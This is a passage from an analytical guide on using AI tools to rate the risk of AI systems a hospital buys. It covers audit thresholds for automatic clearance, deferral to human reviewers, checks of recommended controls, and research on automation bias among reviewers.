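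Software should need 600 clean audits before it clears cases alone, even though few organisations have tested their human reviewers so strictly. When the tool would clear a case, a poor reviewer may waste $600, but can only catch a danger that the tool missed or miss it too. Removing the reviewer removes the chance of catching it, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to remove that protection.

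A small organisation usually cannot get the proof. Suppose the hospital assesses 40 AI systems a year and the tool puts 25 of them in the lowest level. Collecting 600 audits would take 24 years, during which the supplier would have replaced the tool many times. The audits would cost at least $360,000, while each later clearance would save at most $600.

The hospital can keep reviewing everything, with a short review for simple systems. It could also pool its audits with other hospitals that use the same version of the tool on similar purchases. Or it could reduce the loss from a false clearance by limiting each newly cleared system to ten staff and no patient data. A false clearance might then cost $20,000 instead of $200,000. Sixty clean audits would be enough at that level of loss, and the hospital could complete them in under two and a half years.

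The medical director can clear scheduling software in advance without a record of the tool's accuracy, because the clearance relies on the director's judgement of what the software can do. The tool only has to confirm that a product belongs to the cleared class, and someone still has to check that the product has no access to patient data.

### Review bands and changes of level

A reviewer should check scores close to a boundary because small errors can change the level. Suppose a tool scores systems from 0 to 100 and Level II starts at 25. If scores for the same case usually vary by up to four points between runs or assessors, every system that scores from 21 to 29 should go to a reviewer. The reliability tests determine the width of this band. A tool with steadier scores can have a narrower band, which gives the supplier a reason to improve the tool.

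A band also makes it harder to get a system cleared by lowering its score a point or two, though a determined team will aim for 20 instead of 24. It does not protect against a tool that consistently scores too low. In the comparison with 50 professionals, the language models' average scores were lower in every scenario. A tool with that tendency can place a dangerous system well below the band, and only audits of clear "low" ratings would reveal the error.

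When new information arrives, the tool should be able to raise a risk level alone but not lower it. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) talked to risk and compliance practitioners for *De-Risking Automated Decisions* and concluded that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk wherever an assessment leaves room for discretion. A downward change therefore deserves more suspicion than an upward one. It can also remove a later review, as in Canada. Under this rule, the Canadian tool's 15% deduction would take effect only after a reviewer had confirmed that the controls existed.

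This asymmetry costs money. If a monitor checks 200 systems a week and wrongly raises the level of 1% of them, reviewers must handle two false alarms a week. At $600 each, that is about $62,000 a year. A false alarm that suspends the waiting-list system may also make some patients wait longer for an operation. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start lowering levels without looking. The organisation should therefore count how often reviewers reverse an increase, and fix or remove the triggers that are nearly always wrong. It can also set a deadline for each review, so that a mistaken increase does not stay in force because nobody has opened the file.

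### Tools that pass uncertain cases to a person

Deciding which cases a tool may clear alone would be simpler if the tool could identify those it was likely to get wrong. Computer scientists have developed two main ways to attempt this. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a set threshold, and a person handles the rest. Learning to defer can also account for how likely the person is to be right. This matters because a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the reviewer, and passing it on then gains nothing.

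For both methods, an organisation would need past cases that both the tool and its reviewers had judged, with a reliable answer for each. A well-calibrated model is not enough. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that even when the person and the model both give calibrated probabilities, an organisation cannot in general tell from their predictions alone where either has the advantage.

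Where the confidence signal is good, deferral can save a lot of work. Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% with help from clinicians, GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2% of its cases to them and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. A buyer comparing only accuracy would have missed this difference.

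The calculation relies on an assumed success rate for the clinicians, so Chatrath and colleagues also propose reporting the lowest such rate at which the system would still meet its target. An approver could ask a supplier for the same figure. The 76% target is far too low for clearing risky systems without review.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and send the rest to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the gain from dividing the cases this way, partly because people made less effort when the AI was confident.

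All these methods fail when a model is confident and wrong. In Sánchez's main experiment, six leading models from 2026 answered 41 questions by searching folders of invented financial documents, much as a risk management tool searches a project's files. When the folders also contained irrelevant documents, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. A revised scoring method lowers that share to about 50%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a confidence threshold of 80 would have let many errors through under either method. No model declined to answer, but the test gave no credit for declining.

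More capable models will not necessarily be better at recognising when not to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that included unanswerable ones. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at this on average. Those models are now old, so a buyer should repeat the test on the current model by deleting essential facts from the buyer's own files.

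A second model is only a partial safeguard. Sánchez's six models came from six different companies, yet they tended to get the same questions wrong. When at least one model got a question wrong, at least four did 47% of the time, or 14% of the time under the revised scoring.

The choice of which cases to defer can also affect how well reviewers judge them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that common deferral methods pass on a disproportionate share of rare types of case, so a reviewer's queue looks quite different from the full set. They then had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". When half the images were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, they classified only 62% of them correctly, apparently because a long run of identical answers made them doubt their judgement. The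 participants were not experts and received no feedback, so the size of the effect may not carry over to risk specialists. Still, the detection rate in the formula can change with the choice of cases, so an organisation that measures it should use a mix of files like the one its reviewers really see.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out that a tool that learns from its reviewers receives human feedback only on the cases it passes to them. If it confidently clears a dangerous system, no reviewer sees the file and the tool never receives a correction. The organisation should therefore continue random audits of confident clearances for as long as it uses the tool, even after the tool has passed the initial test.

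### When adding a person helps

Sending a case to a reviewer does not guarantee a better decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

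The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI did better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

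Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. Combinations did better than people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which only three of the earlier experiments had tried. Other features of the experiments may explain this correlation. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers.

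*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that dividing the work would help. It models people who overlook how much of the AI's information they already have. If the overlap is large enough, the person and the AI together never do better than the better of the two alone. A reviewer who rereads the intake form that the tool has just scored is in this position, unlike the hospital's specialist, who tried the supplier's software.

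None of this shows that a tool would rate AI systems better without a reviewer. The experiments measured tasks with known answers, and the comparison between five language models and 50 professionals had no correct scores, so nobody yet knows whether tools or professionals are better at rating AI systems alone. An organisation can stop asking reviewers to repeat the tool's work and give them a different part of the assessment.

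### Which tasks practitioners would hand over

Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, asked practitioners how they would divide the work. Twelve safety and security experts on a project developing self-driving forestry machines tried a language model that could search 33 project documents and standards. They spent 10 to 15 minutes giving it tasks of their choice, and they also judged a complete risk assessment it had written.

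None of the experts considered the generated assessment trustworthy. Eight found inaccurate parts, and nine found that it lacked information they expected, such as a description of the system. The experts were least satisfied with the figures for possible damage and risk level, which would matter most for automatic clearance. These figures seemed arbitrary, often with no sensible reasoning behind them.

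They were much more positive about other uses. Nine wanted the model to criticise an assessment a person had already written and look for gaps in it. Four valued it for brainstorming, and some welcomed generic suggestions because specialists can overlook obvious risks. Ten of the 12 said they would use it to support their work, although three warned that checking its output would take extra time.

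The model, Llama 2 7B, was small and is now very old, so the complaints about its accuracy may not apply to current tools. The study also recorded opinions and did not measure whether the model's criticism improved any assessment. Still, the preferred division of work does not depend much on the model's accuracy. An expert can dismiss a wrongly reported gap in an assessment in a few minutes, but a risk score that is wrongly low can clear a dangerous system without human review.

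## Checking the controls a tool recommends

A tool that scores an AI system usually also recommends controls, which can lower the score. The hospital's tool recommended a trial on past patients and a weekly check by a nurse, and the team expected these to cut the score from 12 to 8. Before accepting this reduction, a reviewer needs to know where the recommendations came from and whether the controls would work in this hospital.

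### From a risk to a recommended control

The simplest tools use a fixed mapping table, which links each risk to a control, or an entry in one framework to the nearest entry in another. Anyone can inspect the table, and a company can reuse evidence gathered for one law when it has to comply with a second. The table can mislead when two linked entries only partly overlap. Article 14 of the EU AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR both concern human involvement, so a table might link both to a control called "human oversight". A stop button would help a supplier comply with Article 14, but it doesn't show that a person influences the decisions, which is what matters under Article 22. A table also covers only the risks its makers thought of. As Kaye and Dixon report, the UK's data protection regulator warns users of its AI risk toolkit that their context may involve risks the toolkit leaves out.

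Other tools search a library of controls and retrieve the entries that best match the description of the risk. An entry can match the wording but address a different mechanism. For example, a search for "patients ranked unfairly" might return software for equalising hiring rates. The results also depend on who filled the library and how. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is a large public example. Most of its technical tools are open-source projects on GitHub that developers have copied or bookmarked unusually often. ChatGPT labels each project's purpose and intended users, and the labels are then reviewed. Popularity suggests that developers find a tool convenient, but it is weak evidence that the tool prevents a particular harm. The OECD vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but it states in its disclaimer that it has not vetted the tools themselves,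 and in its disclosures that it does not independently verify what third parties submit.

A language model can instead write a control for the specific case, which helps when no library entry fits. But the control may be too vague to build, or the product may not support it. Before the supplier removed the weekend lock, a model that had read only the intake form could have recommended a Saturday check, even though no nurse could have acted on the results.

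### Do generated suggestions improve the plan?

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRIVY*, tested this for privacy risks. They asked 24 people who build AI products, none of them privacy experts, to assess one of two invented products: an assistant that summarises meetings, or a social media feature that chooses who sees a post. Half used a worksheet, while the other half followed the same steps in a web tool with suggestions from the language model GPT-4.1. Each participant had 25 minutes to describe three risks and 15 minutes to plan controls for them. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results without knowing which version had produced them.

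| Experts' rating of the plan, from 1 to 6 | With the language model | With the worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the identified risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| Good starting point for the product team | 4.69 | 3.42 |
| Tailored to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| Practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

On this scale, 3 means "slightly disagree", 4 "slightly agree" and 5 "agree". The model's users wrote clearly better plans, but the experts agreed only mildly that even those plans would address the risks. Both groups were better at describing risks than at dealing with them.

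The participants were more confident in their plans than the experts were. They considered the plans effective for 56 of the 72 risks (78%), while the experts gave effectiveness an average rating of 3.86. The participants also found the two versions about equally usable and useful. An organisation that asks its staff whether they like a tool may therefore learn little about the quality of the controls they write with it.

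Lee and colleagues deliberately had the model generate questions rather than finished controls, so that users would have to work out answers that suited their product. One question was how a tutoring product could let students limit or delete the data it collects. Some participants wanted more help. Others worried that the suggestions would bias their thinking, and one warned that less experienced colleagues might accept whatever looked good. Two made a point of forming their own view before looking at the suggestions, and one of them proposed that the tool hold back its prompts until the user had written something. A risk management tool could likewise hold back its suggestions until the reviewer has written something.

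The language model may not explain the whole difference between the groups, because one had an interactive web tool and the other a static document. The experts also judged only written plans. Nobody built the controls, and a clearly written plan may have received a higher rating than it deserved. The study supports using a model to draft controls, but it provides no evidence that the controls would have worked.

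### Measures used outside their setting

A control may also rely on a measure that does not suit the system. Kaye and Dixon examined 18 governance tools in detail in their December 2023 review. Seven of them mentioned, recommended or used at least one measure that researchers had criticised as unsuitable for the purpose. Kaye and Dixon call such uses "off-label", borrowing the term for prescribing a drug for a condition it was not approved to treat.

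One of the measures is the four-fifths rule, from US guidelines on hiring issued in 1978. Under the rule, an employer compares the share of applicants it selects from each racial, ethnic or sex group. A rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 50% of men and 38% of women, women's rate is 76% of men's, below the limit. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact, and a larger one may not. In 2023 the chair of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law called the rule "a check" for the start of an investigation.

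Programmers have since built the 80% benchmark into general software for measuring or removing bias. Only one of the 18 governance tools appears to name the rule. Others refer to packages based on it, such as Aequitas and AI Fairness 360, so a reviewer searching their documents for "four-fifths" would find nothing.

Such a package could easily mislead the hospital. Suppose that 90% of patients with full records have their operation within a year, and 75% of patients with thin records do. The ratio is 83%, so the waiting-list system passes. But 10% of the first group and 25% of the second wait longer than a year, so patients with thin records are two and a half times as likely to have a long wait. The same facts look acceptable or alarming depending on which outcome the software counts. Neither figure accounts for how urgently the patients in each group needed surgery.

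The other main example is a pair of methods for explaining a model's output, SHAP and LIME. SHAP adapts a formula from game theory for dividing credit among the players in a team, and uses it to calculate how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction. In one example from the review, a model of Californian house prices, local income contributed +0.92 and the age of the houses −0.22. LIME generates random variations close to the case being explained and fits a simple model to the original model's predictions for them. Because the variations are random, a second run on the same case can give a different explanation.

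Both methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, which Kaye and Dixon say can produce misleading results. In a survey the review cites, many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the numbers represented, and some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular. For the hospital, a SHAP value might show that a low number of recorded appointments pushed a patient down the list, but not whether the patient was well or had no family doctor to record anything. Developers can still use these methods to look for faults in a model, but an explanation does not prove that the ranking is right.

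The 38% figure needs care because a mention was enough to count. Singapore's AI Verify includes software that runs SHAP, whereas a US government audit framework only names AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance to consider. One of the seven tools is the whole OECD catalogue, in which the review found 15 entries with off-label measures. At least one of those entries, Beta Shapley, is a method for valuing training data, not for explaining decisions. The review did not test whether any of the seven had led an organisation to a bad decision.

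There is little sign of correction since. Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, reported that the catalogue's managers agreed with the concerns, could not vet every tool and were working on a way for people to report problems. In November 2025 the OECD still listed SHAP and LIME, with no warning in the short descriptions. Its entry for SHAP describes the method as "theoretically sound". The OECD added new tools in June 2026 under the same disclaimer. Under its published procedure, it removes entries that nobody has updated for two years, so a flawed tool can stay as long as someone keeps its entry updated. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tools* page describes later research in Chile and Canada, including Canada's revised scoring, but Canada was not among the seven and the page reports no correction of the measures.

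Buyers can at least choose the measure themselves. Kaye, interviewed in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024), praised Chile's purchasing rules, under which a government agency tells the supplier how to measure fairness. But Chile's standard bidding terms also suggest LIME, so a buyer that chooses the measure still needs someone who understands the options.

### Five questions about "add human review"

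A reviewer can ask these questions about any recommended control. Asking them in order saves work, because a control that fails an early question must be redesigned before the later ones are worth asking.

1. Does the control address this cause of harm?
2. Is there evidence that it works here?
3. Is it in place, or only documented?
4. Does it create a new risk?
5. What risk remains?

The hospital's system may rank patients with sparse records too low, so the tool recommended adding human review, in which the nurse checks the bottom tenth of the list each week.

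The nurse's check does little about the cause, because the nurse would read the same thin record that caused the system's error. The check would also cover only positions 8,101 to 9,000, so it would miss a patient ranked at 5,000 who should be at 300. The clinical safety specialist therefore redesigns the control so that the software flags thin records anywhere on the list and the nurse calls the patient or the family doctor for the missing facts.

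To test this control, the specialist takes the files of 20 past patients whom the system is known to have ranked too low and mixes them into a batch for the nurse. Suppose the nurse catches 12, or 60%. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, but the hospital now has an estimate from its own staff and records.

A written procedure doesn't show that a nurse has time to follow it. The specialist asks to see the rota, finds out who covers for holidays, and watches the nurse move a patient in the ranking on a Saturday to check the supplier's claim that the lock has gone. Once the system is live, the hospital can also look at the record of changes. If nobody has made a change for several weeks, the ranking may have been right, or nobody may have checked it.

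The new check also has drawbacks. If 600 patients have thin records and each call takes 15 minutes, the first round needs 150 hours, or four weeks of one nurse's time, which the hospital must take from other work. When one patient moves up the list, others move down. Patients who miss the call or need an interpreter may be the ones with the thinnest records, so the check could repeat the original unfairness unless the nurse keeps trying to reach them. Surgeons may also look at the list less carefully if they know a nurse has seen it.

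For the last question, suppose that, judging by the trial on past patients, the system would place 60 of the 9,000 dangerously low. Of those 60, 15 would be in the bottom tenth and 50 have thin records. Suppose too that each patient left too low has a 1% chance of serious harm, independently of the others, and that the nurse catches 60% under either design, which is optimistic for a check that allows two and a half minutes per patient.

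| Control | Misplaced patients the nurse sees | Caught | Still too low | Chance that at least one comes to serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 60 | 45% |
| Check of the bottom tenth | 15 | 9 | 51 | 40% |
| Check of all thin records | 50 | 30 | 30 | 26% |

The redesigned check halves the number of patients in danger, so the hospital should adopt it. But the score is 12 in all three rows, because the UK Government's scale gives every chance between 20% and 50% a likelihood rating of 3, and the impact is still 4. The chance falls below 20% only if no more than 22 patients remain too low, so the nurse would have to catch 38 of the 50, or 76%.

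### When a control may lower the score

A project manager who marks the nurse's check "complete" may mean that the procedure has been written, a nurse has started work, or someone has tested the result. Only a test shows how far the risk has fallen. If the tool lowers the score for a written procedure, as Canada's can, teams can get a lower risk level by writing documents and may avoid the review that would have shown that the control does not work.

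A tool can show teams what they stand to gain from a control by displaying a forecast score next to the current one, with the test result that would justify it. This addresses the possible objection that teams have less reason to build controls if they get no credit until the test. Many tests are also as quick as the one that exposed the weekend lock.

Other controls can be tested properly only in use, because a nurse checking 20 files in a quiet room may catch more problems than a nurse with a full workload. The medical director decided to start with orthopaedic surgery alone, so the hospital can run that test there while fewer patients are exposed. If the supplier later changes how the software flags thin records, the old result no longer counts, and the score should go back up until someone repeats the test.

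The file would show a current score of 12 and a forecast of 8 if the detection rate reaches at least 76%. The nurse's detection rate so far is 60%, so the score stays at 12.

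## Why reviewers defer to a score and what reduces it

The hospital's clinical safety specialist checked the tool's recommendation in detail, including the nurse's rota and the supplier's demonstration version. Many reviewers accept far more without checking. A rating already on the screen affects what even experienced reviewers look for and how readily they disagree.

### Two errors and their opposite

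Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and they divide it into two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong output, such as accepting a likelihood of 2 because the form says nurses can change the order at any time. An omission error is missing a danger because the tool did not flag it. If the tool's list had left out the risk to patients with thin records, the specialist could have checked every risk on the list and still approved a dangerous system.

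Undue distrust, also called algorithm aversion, is the opposite of automation bias. It means rejecting a tool's output when it is right, and it can do just as much harm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of military decisions, gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A specialist who dismissed a correct high risk rating could likewise let a dangerous system into the hospital.

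### What wrong suggestions did to radiologists

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

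A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested the effect of false alarms. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) where there was none.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable: false alarm |
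|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare images with a correct suggestion to images with an incorrect one. They do not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion, so part of the fall may come from losing useful help. The AI product was also simulated, and a deployed product may make fewer or less plausible mistakes. The brain-scan study compares the same scans with and without AI, which is a cleaner test, but it had only three readers at each level of experience.

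In both studies, experience reduced commission errors, but it may not protect people from omission errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered the share found by the six strongest readers by 14.5 points.

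One possible explanation is that strong readers find subtle cancers by searching the whole image, and search less when the software leaves an area unmarked. A risk management tool could have the same effect on a senior specialist who works through its list of risks. This matters especially for false clearances, because the danger in those cases is usually missing from the list.

### Why agreeing is easier than overriding

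The closest parallel to a risk assessment that a tool has already filled in comes from auditing. Every year, auditors rate the factors that could lead to a serious error in a client's accounts, and many firms copy last year's ratings into this year's form. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, asked 111 junior auditors to rate 19 risk factors from 1 to 5. The client's circumstances had changed, so 14 ratings should have differed from last year's and five should have stayed the same.

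About half the auditors received a form already filled in with last year's ratings and evidence. The others received a blank form and could look up the same information in a separate file. Some auditors in each group also received written guidance, described below.

| Form | Guidance | Changed risks moved in the right direction (of 14) | Unchanged risks left alone (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled | No | 7.39 | 4.57 |
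| Blank | No | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Prefilled | Yes | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank | Yes | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Without guidance, auditors with the prefilled form missed almost half the changes, but they were less likely to change a rating that was still correct. If the success rates for changed and unchanged risks stayed the same, the prefilled form would produce more correct ratings overall whenever fewer than about 62% of the risks had changed.

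When the prefilled answer was wrong, the prefilled form cut the auditors' success rate from 70% to 53%. The point of a review is to find these wrong answers. But if a risk management tool is usually right, an organisation that tracks only the overall accuracy of its reviewed assessments could miss this effect and conclude that prefilling works well.

Anchoring, the pull of a first number on later estimates, probably explains little of this gap, because both groups could see last year's ratings. The groups differed in what happened if an auditor did nothing, since the prefilled form kept last year's rating and the blank form was left without one.

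Saved effort better explains why auditors keep a rating. Keeping it only requires finding a few facts that support it, while changing it requires weighing all the facts and then picking a new number. The prefilled form reduced accuracy most among auditors who cared less about being accurate. Auditors one standard deviation below the average on that measure got about 3.4 fewer changed risks right than similar auditors with a blank form. For those one standard deviation above it, the difference was 0.6.

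*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how the effort of correcting errors affects reviewers. In the study, 2,784 people recruited online checked carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged a figure as wrong engaged less and accepted more of the wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

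In many approval workflows, a reviewer can agree with the tool in one click but must write a justification, and sometimes attend a meeting, to override it. The justification is useful to whoever reads the file later, but having to write it discourages the reviewer from finding reasons to disagree.

Bonner and Majors propose another mechanism, implied endorsement. Auditors who are unsure may take a prefilled rating as a sign that their firm is content with it. Consistent with this, the prefilled form did more damage among auditors who thought it acceptable to keep last year's rating when uncertain, although the statistical evidence was weak. A hospital that buys a tool and displays its score at the top of the page sends a similar signal, whatever its policy on independent judgement.

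Overriding a score can also be riskier for the reviewer than agreeing with it. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, points out that if people hold the algorithm responsible for a decision, an employee who departs from it takes on that responsibility personally. If a specialist accepts a low score and patients are harmed, the supplier, the project team and the medical director share the blame. But when the specialist raises the score and the purchase is delayed for three months without any danger being found, only the specialist's name is on the override.

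The evidence for this last mechanism is weaker. Kahn and colleagues note that people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, but Bonner and Majors could not confirm that auditors kept old ratings to avoid regret. Their questions about regret also measured ordinary worries about budgets and missed errors.

### Reviewers with aims of their own

A reviewer can also go wrong without deferring much. In 2023 the European Commission's research centre ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. A third decided alone. The others received recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and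 nationality or a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The participants followed the two AIs equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants could override it in favour of the applicants they preferred. The same people could therefore follow bad advice and reject good advice, depending on their own preferences.

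The overseers followed the AI's advice in about 55% of cases, little more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin between two applicants. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, therefore wrote in an early account that overseers "largely ignored" the AI. This failure differs from the radiologists'. A reviewer who often disagrees with a tool may still not disagree in the right cases.

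Money may have played a part. Participants earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, at about 91% against 85%. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and no change to a review screen would remove that conflict.

### When professionals overrule the tool

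The strongest evidence that people can resist a wrong score comes from child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied call workers who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The workers had a risk score for each call, but some scores were wrong because a software fault miscalculated some of the information about families' earlier contact with child-welfare services.

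The call workers followed some scores but not others, and their judgement reduced the effect of the faulty ones. They could see a family's correct history in another data system and were free to contradict the score. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they used their experience and outside information to send some low-scoring calls for investigation.

The study used real calls about children. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people might behave differently with hypothetical cases in a laboratory, which is a reason to be careful with most of the other experiments here. But the study did not randomly assign workers access to the second data system, so it cannot show how much of the resistance came from the extra information and how much from the freedom to disagree.

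Experienced auditors have shown the opposite problem. *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026), a university news article, describes two experiments by Peecher and colleagues with auditors in the Netherlands. The researchers suspected that auditors who felt weak in AI would discount good AI-based advice to protect their self-esteem. Before working through an audit case, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest.

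Those who had written about their weakest skill discounted the advice heavily, while those who had written about their strongest discounted it much less. Moone gives no effect sizes. Relying more on the advice was an improvement only because the advice was good, and the same exercise might make auditors accept bad advice. Still, the result suggests that a specialist may reject a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as a worry about being replaced or having a weakness exposed.

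### What separates the cases

The clearest difference is what **other information** the reviewers had. The call workers could look up a family's history and see that the score rested on wrong data. The weekend lock was equally plain evidence once the specialist had found it. The radiologists had the full image, but an ambiguous shadow contradicts a suggested rating less plainly than a database entry does. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) similarly reports from earlier research that medical professionals are especially prone to follow wrong suggestions when they have little to question them with.

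**Expertise** has had more mixed effects. It helped against false alarms in the two radiology studies, but the performance of the strongest readers in Povyakalo's study fell the most when the software failed to mark a cancer. Barot describes a psychiatric study in which clinicians who knew such systems well followed recommendations less often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Such general distrust leads clinicians to reject good advice along with bad.

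A reviewer's attitude to AI can matter as much as skill. Beck and colleagues surveyed their participants about AI a week before the task, and the answers predicted performance better than age, sex or any other demographic measure. Participants who were sceptical of AI detected more errors and were more accurate overall. But the task had clear right answers and the participants were not professionals in the field, so a hospital should not choose reviewers for their dislike of AI.

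**Visible errors** make people more watchful, but people can also overreact to them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore become less careful after a tool has been right for months. Barot describes an experiment in which people forecast how well songs would do. After seeing an algorithm make mistakes, they turned to human forecasts, even though these could have twice the algorithm's error rate.

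### Judging before seeing the score

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers record their own rating before they see the tool's. The evidence for this is suggestive. Barot discusses an experiment in which doctors followed bad advice whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human. Barot takes this to mean that the doctors may not have been deferring to a machine, and that advice influences people who have not yet formed a view.

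Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. All participants classified aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail before receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, or an estimated 8.3% and 18.2% of the trials with wrong advice. The radiologists, who saw a suggestion with the image, misjudged 55% to 80% of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to prove that the order of judgment and advice matters, and neither experiment varied it.

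Committing first could make people too attached to their own answer. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that undue distrust was more common than automation bias in both groups. The cadet figure is probably much too high. Its 516 trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44% with an AI), so they seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and kept that answer.

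A first rating takes some time, and a rushed reviewer may enter any number just to reach the next page. It also helps only if the reviewer feels free to revise it. Barot reports that people are most likely to become more accurate where their opinion and the algorithm's advice conflict, so a reviewer who disagrees with the score should recheck the evidence rather than defend the first rating.

### Delaying suggestions as well as scores

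A reviewer's own first rating does little against omission errors if the reviewer has already read the tool's list of risks, so the list also has to be held back at first. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia developed a tool on this principle, described in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026). In early workshops, an AI added its ideas to the team's board every five to seven minutes, which participants found intrusive and patronising. The final version gave hints only on request. One participant said that nobody in the team wanted to use it until they had come up with their own ideas.

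The researchers then ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with the AI and some without. Teams assessed either a chatbot companion or a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant, and outside raters scored the results.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks identified | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility of the risks (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
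| Controls proposed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Effectiveness of the controls (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.40 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The AI improved most ratings for the chatbot. For kidney allocation, teams proposed twice as many controls, but the quality of their work changed little. The hospital's waiting-list system is more like the kidney case. The risks people thought of themselves were more often long-term or about the wider system, while the AI's were mostly about faults in the model.

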